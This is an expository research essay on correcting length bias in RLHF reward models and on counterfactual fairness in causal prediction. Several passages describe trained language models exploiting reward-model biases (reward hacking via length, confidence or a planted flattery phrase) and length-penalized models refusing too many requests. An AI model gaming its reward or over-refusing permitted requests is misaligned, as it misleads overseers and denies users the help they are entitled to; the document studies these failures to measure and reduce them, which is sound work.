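Many methods for correcting a reward model that favors long answers aim for scores that don't correlate with length. But if good answers tend to be longer, even a reward model with no length bias will give scores that correlate with length.

### Zero correlation and zero effect

Let Q be an answer's quality and L its length, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.6. Suppose a reward model scores quality exactly, so R = Q. Two equally good answers then get the same score whatever their lengths. A regression of R on L nevertheless gives a slope of 0.6. A developer who mistakes this slope for bias and subtracts it gets

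R′ = Q − 0.6·L

The covariance of R′ with L is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so R′ is uncorrelated with length. The variance of R′ is 1 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.64 and its covariance with Q is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so its correlation with quality is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, down from 1. R′ also penalizes length, which the original score did not. If two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one scores 0.6 lower.

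Now suppose the reward model is biased, with R = Q + 0.5·L. The slope is 1.1, and subtracting 1.1·L leaves Q − 0.6·L again. For a bias of any size b, the slope is 0.6 + b and the result is the same. The right amount to subtract is b, the effect of length with quality held fixed, but we can't tell from scores and lengths alone how much of the slope is b.

| Score | Correlation with length | Effect of length at equal quality | Correlation with quality |
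|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Q + 0.5·L | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Q − 0.6·L | 0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The biased score tracks quality better than the corrected one. By this measure, the correction helps only if b is above about 2.1, meaning that a standard deviation of length counts more than twice as much as a standard deviation of quality.

The last column matters because it determines how much training improves the answers. If Q and L are normally distributed among the original model's answers, RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from that model raises average quality by

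ρ·√(2D)

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality and D is the amount of drift, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the same drift, training on Q − 0.6·L therefore achieves 80% of the possible improvement.

Q − 0.6·L is still the best score for improving answers as much as possible without changing their average length. Training on Q makes answers longer, because better answers tend to be longer. A company that pays for every token might therefore prefer Q − 0.6·L, but it would be giving up some quality for shorter answers, which is different from removing a bias.

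### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest method is to subtract a length penalty from the reward, giving R − λ·length. This doesn't hold quality fixed. The developer picks λ, and the result is unbiased only if λ equals b. Ryan Park and colleagues added such a penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one setting, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries about 56% of the time without the penalty and about 45% with it. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the drop may be due to chance in training.

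Post-hoc calibration, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of average score against length, then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score. This is the Q − 0.6·L correction with a curve in place of a straight line. It is right only if true quality is unrelated to length. Huang and colleagues reported an average gain of 2.93 points on the RewardBench benchmark across 33 reward models. Language models trained on the calibrated scores gained about 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate.

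Lamparth and colleagues tested the method again on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 answers, and the one with the highest reward score was selected. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Only this within-prompt correlation affects the selection, because best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt.

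Correcting for length across questions can create a bias against longer answers. Suppose one question has answers of 10 and 20 words that both score 1, and a harder question has answers of 110 and 120 words that both score 3. Within each question, length makes no difference to the score. But a line fitted to all four points has a slope of about 0.02 per word, and subtracting it puts the longer answer to each question about 0.2 points behind the shorter one.

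Four of the five reward models ended with a bias toward shorter answers on AlpacaEval, but all five ended with a bias toward longer ones on grade-school math problems. This may be because hard problems have longer answers with lower scores, which would make the slope of score against length negative.

### Separating length during training

Other methods change how the reward model learns, for example by balancing the training pairs so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this for WebGPT, the correlation between score and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model lost most of its ability to predict which answers people prefer. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

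A method called ODIN gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. Training pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head. In the example with Q and L, if the heads must add up to Q and the quality head must be uncorrelated with length, the quality head has to be Q − 0.6·L. The length head is then 0.6·L, so discarding it discards information about quality.

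In ODIN's own evaluation, the quality head kept most of its accuracy, and language models trained on it scored better than ordinary RLHF models at the same answer length. Two later groups could not reproduce the benefit. Yuyan Bu and colleagues found that ODIN's answers won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary RLHF model and lost 31%, though the two models' answers differed in average length. In the other replication, the model did worse after training than before, so the training run may simply have failed.

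Bu and colleagues found that both balancing and two-headed training more than doubled the reward model's errors on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer answer. Their own method keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. The resulting model won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF model and lost 28%, with answers 33 tokens shorter on average. This result comes from only one training run, but the approach makes sense if a longer answer is better for some questions and worse for others.

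### Causal regularization

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the effect of length instead of its correlation with the score. They call a reward model *counterfactually invariant* to length if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′

where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the answer had length z. Training on this condition directly would require the same answer at several lengths. Wang and colleagues consider such answers very hard to produce, so they train on a condition they can check without them, namely that the score is statistically independent of length. They sort answers into length bins and add a term to the training loss:

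λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

Here P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much two distributions differ, and the sum covers all pairs of bins. The term is zero when every bin has the same distribution of scores.

Wang and colleagues describe independence from length as a necessary but not sufficient condition for counterfactual invariance. Its necessity depends on their causal diagram, in which the part of an answer that length does not affect is independent of length. If careful writers produce longer and better answers, but length itself has no effect on quality, then the score R = Q is counterfactually invariant but not independent of length. The extra term would then push the reward model away from this correct score and toward Q − 0.6·L.

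A second version comes closer to holding quality fixed by applying the term separately to the answers that graders chose and those they rejected. If quality had only two levels and graders always chose a good answer over a bad one, the correct score would be constant within each group, so the term would not change it, however quality and length were related. Real answers vary in quality within each group, so some of the problem remains.

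To study length bias, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with different settings and compared the results with those from an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. Their models generally had higher win rates at a given answer length. A stronger regularization term also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher, but this doesn't show whether those answers were better.

Their experiment on flattery had a clearer target because they planted the bias themselves. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. After ordinary RLHF, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. Regularization reduced this to 63%, and to 20% when applied separately to chosen and rejected answers. The user's suggestion in these prompts was always correct, so the experiment measured reliance on a phrase,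 not willingness to agree with mistakes.

Regularization can reduce accuracy along with bias. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a certain topic. When the topic was acting, the two-group version cut the measured bias from 20.9 to 7.7, but accuracy on reviews that did not mention acting fell from 75.5% to 54.8%, little better than guessing. The simpler version cut the bias only to 13.2 but raised accuracy to 89.5%. On restaurant reviews, the two-group version both reduced bias and raised accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues caution that the poor movie results may come from a failed training run.

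### Training on counterfactual pairs

A more direct way to teach a reward model the effect of length is to create pairs in which length and content vary separately. Some pairs have the same content at different lengths, and others have different content at the same length. If a developer labels a same-content pair as a tie, the Bradley–Terry model fits that label only when the two scores are equal. For a score of Q + b·L, this forces b to be zero. The reward model can still learn the correct score Q, even if Q correlates with length. In equal-length pairs, the reward model has to predict the winner from content because length doesn't differ.

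These pairs supply the overlap that ordinary preference data lack, much as selling the combined tablet's drugs separately would. But if the developer always labels the shorter version as the winner, training will add a penalty for length.

Hyeonji Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on counterfactual pairs and used it in RLHF. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and the answers became shorter. Lamparth and colleagues point out that one of the accuracy measures covers only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that had become biased against long answers would therefore do well on it.

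A related method, RRM, requires no rewriting. It pairs a prompt's real answer with an answer written for a different prompt and labels the second one the loser. A long, polished answer to the wrong question therefore loses, which teaches the reward model not to pick winners by features unrelated to the prompt. The length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5% and answers became shorter, but the reward model's score on reasoning tasks fell from 94.6 to 90.6.

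As in RATE, the rewriter may add facts along with length. Labeling such a pair a tie then trains the reward model to ignore those facts, so this method too can remove quality.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal state and don't retrain it. They take correct answers to math problems in a concise and a verbose version and record the state h of the last layer for each. The difference between the two average states, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. For every new answer they then remove that direction:

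h_new = h − (p·h)·p

This is zero ablation along a single direction. If the score is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, w·h, the edit changes it to

w·h − (w·p)(p·h)

So this method also subtracts a measure of length from the score, but it uses the network's internal representation of "verbose or concise" instead of a word count. On the examples used to find p, the verbose and concise versions now have exactly the same average score, because their average states differ only along p.

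The question and the correctness of the answer are therefore fixed, but the amount of explanation varies. If a verbose solution is easier to follow, the edit also removes credit for that clarity. This may not matter when choosing between right and wrong answers to math problems. Fein and colleagues found that the edit narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

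Lamparth and colleagues put this method through the same best-of-N test as post-hoc calibration:

| | Original | Post-hoc calibration | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of correlation with length within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Size of correlation with length within a prompt, math | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of selected answers, math | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |
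| Reward models with better / worse win rate | – | 2 / 2 | 4 / 1 |

Removing the direction did better in every row, but most of the accuracy gain on math came from one older reward model. Lamparth and Fein, who are among the developers of the direction-removal method, ran the calibration with a default setting that the calibration's developers had found was not the best on RewardBench.

In experiments by Fein and colleagues, removing single directions reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. It was much less effective against flattery and a reward model's preference for the writing style of particular language models.

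### When the bias moves elsewhere

A correction that removes the effect of length can still make answers worse, because reward models overvalue other features too. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where correcting one bias leads the trained language model to exploit another.

Confidence is a likely candidate, because reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound certain. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. Hedges and qualifications also add words, so a length penalty lowers the scores of answers that contain them even further.

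Flattery also correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people describing a conflict in which other Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. When they instead classified answers by a yes-or-no verdict that each model had given separately, they found no reliable difference in length.

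### What an audit cannot detect

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of prompts and answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the *audit distribution*. RLHF then produces a language model whose answers have a different distribution, so a correction that looks perfect in the audit can still do harm on the new model's answers.

To see how, suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weights, although only quality matters. In the audit set, the three are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The developer removes length completely, leaving confidence plus quality. Assume again that the original language model's answers are normally distributed, and set the strength of the drift penalty to 1. Training then raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the score. So removing length from the score changes the average of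 every other feature by minus its correlation with length *in the language model's own answers*:

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | bias substitution |
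| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit set are identical in all four rows, so any measurement on the audit set gives the same result in each, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove this as an impossibility theorem. Adding more features or answers to the audit set does not help, because the rows differ in the language model that will be trained.

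In the original proof, length and confidence have a correlation of +0.5, so removing length lowers confidence. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as redirection, so their category of bias substitution, despite its name, includes cases where the trained model relies less on the other feature.

Benchmarks that only check rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves all rankings unchanged, but it makes the penalty for drift 25% stronger relative to the score. In the example with Q and L, subtracting 0.6·L shrinks the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 0.8, so training with the same settings would also change the model less.

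According to a matching theorem, a developer can distinguish the four outcomes by training one language model with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, then comparing their answers on true quality and on every feature that should not matter. The theorem follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes, so it is mainly useful as a checklist. It also assumes that someone can measure true quality and list all the irrelevant features, both of which are hard in practice.

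The impossibility theorem shows only that audits can fail, not how often they do. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. The theorem also applies only when the audit set differs from the original language model's answers. If the audit uses those answers, the developer can reweight them to estimate what training will do. This estimate is unreliable when there is too little overlap, meaning that training favors answers the original model rarely produces.

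### A length penalty in training

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

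| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Compared with no penalty, the larger penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens and reduced accuracy on open questions by 15 percentage points. Stated confidence rose by 4 points but became less reliable, with its AUROC for predicting correctness falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems.

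Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution. The loss of accuracy is well supported, but its size is uncertain because there were four runs, and the 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty is 29% to 52%. The evidence that confidence replaced length is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after training, or whether the language model refused to answer more often. Rates of flattery did not change significantly.

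The experiment also doesn't show that removing a length bias causes harm. The researchers chose the penalty rather than estimating it from a measured bias. In earlier tests, the same reward model had penalized verbose math answers, and training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. Its scores correlated with length at 0.13 among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, but part of that may reflect quality. The penalty may therefore have acted like subtracting 0.6·L from a score that was already correct, in which case overcorrection would explain the loss of accuracy without any substitution.

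The result covers only one small language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It does not show whether counterfactual pairs or causal regularization would have the same effect. Lamparth and colleagues find some support in work by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, who applied a length penalty to three other language models. Late in training, the answers still got worse, and the models refused too many requests. But Miao and colleagues illustrated the refusals with examples and did not measure whether the penalty had made them more common.

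### What a developer would need to report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. For five methods, they found at least one setting in which the trained or selected answers got worse. Evaluations of twelve others reported better answers but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution, and evaluations of the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the answers.

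None of the 30 reported enough to certify success, but this doesn't mean that they failed. The standard requires that no irrelevant feature change, and no list of such features is ever complete. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer can certify at most "no substitution within the measured panel." They recommend tracking at least length, confidence, flattery and correctness after best-of-N selection or a short training run. They also advise repeating the test with a second, unrelated language model, because the same correction can help one model and harm another.

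If the answers get worse, they suggest applying only a fraction c of the correction and trying several values. In the example with a bias of 0.5, the full correction subtracts 1.1·L and the right one subtracts 0.5·L, so the best value of c is about 0.45, provided the developer rescales the scores to the same spread each time. If the reward model was already unbiased, the best value of c is zero. In both cases, the developer needs a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model, such as correct answers to factual questions or ratings by people who know the subject.

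## What does counterfactual fairness hold fixed?

A researcher can test how length affects a reward model's score by writing a longer version of an answer and scoring both. A lender can't test whether an applicant's sex affected a decision this way, because there is no second version of the applicant. It has to work out what the applicant's record would have looked like if their sex had been different, which means deciding which facts about the applicant to hold fixed.

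### Computing a counterfactual

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for a protected attribute such as race or sex, X for the other features in the record, and U for the unobserved background variables in a structural causal model. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other possible value a′ of the attribute,

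P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that someone sets A to a′. Both sides condition on the person's actual record, x and a. Computing the right-hand side takes three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the background variables from the record.
2. *Action*: set A to a′.
3. *Prediction*: recompute everything that A affects, using the same background variables, and run the predictor on the result.

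The definition therefore holds fixed the background variables and any feature that A does not affect, and it lets the other features change.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a simplified version, let X = A + U be a person's taste for red cars, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 has U = 2. Holding U fixed, the same driver would have had X = 2 outside the group.

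| Predictor of accidents | Real record (A = 1, X = 3) | Only A flipped (A = 0, X = 3) | Counterfactual (A = 0, X = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The predictor X results in a higher charge for this driver because of their group membership, A, even though A is not an input. The predictor X − A takes A as an input and is counterfactually fair, because subtracting A removes the part of X that A caused.

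### Flipping one entry in the record

A simpler test changes only the entry for A in the record. As the table shows, the unfair predictor passes this test and the fair one fails. A person outside the group whose X is 3 has U = 3, so flipping the entry compares the driver with a more aggressive person.

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, give a similar example about loans. A model gives a 27-year-old man with an income of 65,000 a 60% chance of a loan. Changing only the entry for sex holds fixed the things that sex influences. This compares him with a woman who has the same income, and ignores the influence of sex on job opportunities and therefore on income.

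*CAFP* (2026) still uses this method. It runs a model on the real record and on the same record with A flipped, then averages the two outputs to approximate counterfactual fairness. Averaging leaves the predictor X unchanged. For X − A, it gives 2.5 for the real driver and 1.5 for the counterfactual one, so averaging makes a fair predictor unfair.

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) points out that someone may want to know what would have happened if an applicant's sex had been different at the moment of applying. Flipping sex alone answers this question correctly, because the applicant's grades and test scores already exist by then and should stay as they are.

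### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year law grades from race, sex, college grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex affect both college grades and LSAT scores, which left no recorded feature that a fair predictor could use directly. They therefore built two predictors from inferred background variables:

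- *Fair K* assumes that a hidden variable, knowledge, affects college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades and is independent of race and sex. It estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that alone.
- *Fair Add* predicts college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, and keeps only the amounts by which each student's real results differ from those predictions.

| Model | Inputs | Prediction error (RMSE) |
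|---|---|---|
| Full | everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | college grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | differences from predicted results | 0.918 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. But Kusner and colleagues believe that first-year grades are biased too, so the full model may be more accurate partly because it reproduces that bias.

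"Counterfactual Fairness" tests the other two models for fairness by treating the knowledge model as the truth and using it to generate students with their actual and with changed attributes. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex did, because sex had very little effect on college grades or LSAT scores in the fitted knowledge model. The unaware model showed a similar pattern with smaller shifts. The test shows how these predictors would treat people if the knowledge model were right, but it gives no evidence that the knowledge model is right.

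### A score of 80 or 120

Fair Add also assumes that belonging to a group shifts everyone's results by the same amount. Suppose that scores on some test follow

X = 100 − 10A + E

where A is 0 or 1 and E is a background variable whose distribution is symmetric about 0. A person with A = 1 scores 70. Then 70 = 90 + E, so E = −20, and setting A to 0 gives a counterfactual score of 80.

Now replace E by (1 − 2A)·E:

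X = 100 − 10A + (1 − 2A)·E

When A is 0, the score is 100 + E, as before. When A is 1, it is 90 − E, which has the same distribution as 90 + E because E is symmetric. Both models therefore predict the same distribution of scores in each group, and they would still agree if an experimenter assigned A at random. But for a person with A = 1 and a score of 70, the new model gives 70 = 90 − E, so E = 20 and the counterfactual score is 100 + 20 = 120.

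The models disagree only about which person in one group corresponds to which person in the other. With a constant shift, people keep their rank when they change groups, while in the other model the ranks reverse. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, describes the general case, in which each person has a potential score for each value of A. If the two scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the expected counterfactual score in this example is 100 − 20ρ, which is 80 for ρ = 1, 100 for ρ = 0 and 120 for ρ = −1. Nobody observes both scores for the same person, so no amount of data determines ρ. Kusner and colleagues warned from the start that even experiments on every variable generally can't refute the equations behind a counterfactual.

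Reversed ranks are hard to believe, and we can exclude them by assuming that A = 1 is a disadvantage that never raises anyone's score. The reversed model violates this assumption because a person with A = 1 who scores 110 would score only 80 with A = 0. But the disadvantage might still lower some scores by 30 points and leave others unchanged, with an average reduction of 10, so the counterfactual score of the person who got 70 remains uncertain.

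### Which effects count as unfair

The original definition treats every effect of the attribute as unfair, while path-specific versions allow some effects as legitimate. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects people's educational opportunities, which affect test scores both by improving academic preparation and through things like access to test coaching. The admissions committee might accept the effect through preparation but not the other.

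A path-specific counterfactual changes the attribute along the unfair routes only. Suppose an applicant scored 60, and that with the other group's opportunities they would have gained 10 points through better preparation and 5 through coaching. The original definition gives a counterfactual score of 75. If only the coaching route is unfair, preparation keeps its actual value and the counterfactual score is 65.

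Choosing which routes to permit is a moral and political judgment. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, rejected a larger share of women than of men, largely because women applied to more competitive departments. Kusner and colleagues judge that difference acceptable if the choice of department was under the applicants' control. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from the less competitive subjects could call the route through department choice unfair, and the admissions records would look the same either way. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) calls the permitted routes "policy-accepted mediators", a term that doesn't specify whose policy it is. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' example, the college that the rule is supposed to constrain chooses the permitted routes itself.

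In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) tries to replace this judgment with a measurement. A severe visual impairment makes driving more dangerous, and it seems fair for a licensing office to consider driving ability, although this violates counterfactual fairness. Beigang proposes that an attribute may affect a prediction no more than it affects the real outcome. If the impairment raises the risk of an accident by 10 percentage points, it may raise the predicted risk by up to 10 points.

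Beigang's rule works for driving but is less convincing where other people's prejudice affects the outcome. Silva describes a business owner who is more likely to default on a loan because customers avoid the business over the owner's ethnicity. The rule would allow the bank to count that higher risk against the owner.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. It needs no causal model, and many researchers consider it crude because it doesn't constrain how individuals are treated. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to it.

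A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background variables it uses are independent of the attribute A, because a prediction made only from variables independent of A is itself independent of A.

The converse, that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one, is controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter treat the original predictor's output as the background variable and define a new predictor that returns this variable unchanged. Setting the protected attribute A to another value then has no effect on the new predictor, so it is counterfactually fair in the causal model they invented.

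Silva replies that calling a prediction a background variable does not make it a cause of someone's test score. The example with 80 and 120 illustrates his point. The predictor X + 10A has the same distribution in both groups whichever model is true, so it satisfies demographic parity under both. It returns 80 for the person who scored 70. With a constant shift, that person's counterfactual score is 80 and the predictor returns 80 again, so it is counterfactually fair. With reversed ranks, the counterfactual score is 120 and the predictor returns 120, so it is counterfactually unfair. Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair therefore depends on an assumption about individuals.

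Silva also points out that a counterfactually fair predictor can violate demographic parity, because it may use features that A does not cause but that can still be correlated with A.

Silva is right that the criteria differ, but Rosenblatt and Witter's construction exposes a practical weakness. They acknowledge that they are free to choose the causal model. A company that writes both its predictor and the causal model used to audit it has the same freedom, and nobody can use data to refute the part of the model that matters.

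Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law-school study. They compared Kusner and colleagues' methods with a simple one that converts each student's grade into a standard score within their group, then rescales it to the whole population. The simple method's error was 0.919, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge model and 0.908 for the method based on differences from predicted results. Predictions from that last method still clearly differed between groups. Silva answers that such a difference may mean the fitted causal model is wrong, and that this is not an argument about the definition.

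*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the claimed equivalence as an established result, despite the reply. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves only one direction, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley case if sex and admission have no common causes. The original definition would then require equal overall admission rates for men and women, whichever departments they chose.

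*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) makes a more careful link. It holds fixed one latent variable inferred from the record and draws new values for the remaining noise in the counterfactual, because it treats noise as passing disturbances, such as a loud neighbor on the day of an assignment. Counterfactual fairness then reduces to demographic parity among people with the same latent value, which developers can enforce with existing statistical methods. But drawing new noise still amounts to assuming that ρ is 0 among people with the same latent value.

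### People missing from the data

Fawkes and colleagues raise a problem that comes before the choice between 80 and 120. Most causal models in this field imply *ignorability*, meaning that people's potential scores are independent of their group. In the law-school example, this means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average have looked just like the women who applied. Randomized trials guarantee this, but it is doubtful among law-school applicants, because some of those men might have been discouraged from applying had they been born female.

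Selection can hide most of the effect of A. Suppose the constant-shift model holds in the whole population, E is normal with a standard deviation of 10, and only people who score above 110 apply. The average score among applicants is then about 115.3 for A = 0 and 113.7 for A = 1. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 1.5 because people with A = 1 need a higher E to score above 110. An analyst who fits the model to applicants will conclude that an applicant with A = 1 who scored 112 would have scored about 113.5 with A = 0, when the correct answer is 122.

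Fawkes and colleagues describe an applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. Such an applicant has overcome far more than others with the same grades, but the usual models would treat them as an average applicant without the disability. Silva objects that a fair predictor can use both potential scores. If the disability never raises a score, a disabled applicant will rank at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same grades. This is correct, but it allows the two to tie. How much higher the disabled applicant should rank depends on the size of the disability's effect, which the applicants' records understate.

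In some datasets, ignorability provably fails. The Adult dataset, which researchers often use in fairness studies, includes everyone in a census sample who worked and earned more than a small amount. Women were about 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. A woman who meets the conditions is certain to be included. If ignorability held within the dataset, her probability of inclusion had she been born male would be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible. This result assumes that sex at birth is as good as random in the general population. Two published studies of path-specific fairness used this dataset, and Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the effects estimated in those studies lack the necessary justification.

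When ignorability fails, a predictor that is fair according to one of these models still satisfies demographic parity on the data used to fit it, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that the predictor offers no further guarantee. So a developer who fits a standard model to a selected group may get only demographic parity, even though counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ in theory.

### The cost of the rule

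Even with a correct causal model, counterfactual fairness can have unwelcome results. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants, some of them from a group with fewer educational opportunities. The best policy that satisfied the rule was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission, whatever their race or test score.

Let p be the highest chance of admission that any applicant has. Under the rule, the chance of an applicant with chance p must equal the average chance over all the people they might have been in the other group. If they might have had any test score, that average covers everyone in the other group. No one's chance is higher than p, so the average can equal p only if everyone in that group has chance p. The chance of anyone else in the first applicant's group must also equal an average over the other group, so every applicant has chance p.

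The constant-shift model, in which the attribute changes everyone's score by the same amount, is an exception. In that model, the college can admit people above 110 if A is 0 and above 100 if A is 1, and each applicant would have received the same decision in the other group. If the two potential scores are normal with a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, any counterfactual score is possible and only a lottery satisfies the rule exactly. Whether the college can use a sensible admissions policy or must hold a lottery thus depends on the same untestable correlation. A rule that tolerated small differences would be less sensitive to it.

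Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a more general result. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness has an alternative that every decision maker in a certain class would prefer. In the simulation, this class consists of people who want more graduates and either want more students from the disadvantaged group or are indifferent to how many are admitted. Choosing cutoffs separately for each group could increase both numbers. The theorem does not cover someone who values equal treatment for its own sake, and it treats graduation rates as given even if discrimination affects them.

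Silva stresses that the original definition concerns predictions. A college can start from fair predictions and then add other rules, such as a minimum intake from some background. He concedes that a fair prediction doesn't change an applicant's real chances of graduating or repaying a loan. He thinks society should share the cost of failure, for example by using public funds to cover part of a bank's risk.

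Counterfactual fairness doesn't suit every decision. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, give the example of child welfare workers, who must investigate whenever a child is in danger. That duty doesn't depend on how much danger the child would have faced as a member of another race. They prefer a criterion that changes the decision instead of the attribute. It compares error rates between groups, with errors measured against what would happen if nobody intervened.

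### Working without a complete causal model

Much recent work tries to rely on less causal knowledge. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that accurate causal graphs are difficult to build, and instead matches credit applicants with people of similar merit in another group. If the measures of merit include things that the attribute affects, such as income, matching has the same fault as flipping an entry.

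Ceragioli and Primiero need a causal graph but not structural equations. They remove every feature that the attribute affects and run the classifier on the rest. To ask how a bank would have treated a married man had he been divorced, they drop his income and work experience but keep his sex, degree and test score. The method requires a classifier that works with missing inputs, and it discards any information his income gave about him as an individual, which the abduction step was meant to preserve.

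*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses cases where the graph is in doubt, and measures unfairness by how often a decision changes when the counterfactual record replaces the real one. Knowing the graph would not be enough to determine the counterfactual, because the models that give 80 and 120 have the same graph, with a single arrow from A to X.

An analyst can instead report the full range of answers that the data allow. Suppose half of group 0 and 30% of group 1 pass a test, and that group membership is as good as random. Between 20% and 50% of all people would pass in group 0 but fail in group 1, depending on how each person's results in the two groups are related. Dividing by the 70% who fail in group 1 shows that someone in group 1 who failed would have had between a 29% and a 71% chance of passing in group 0.

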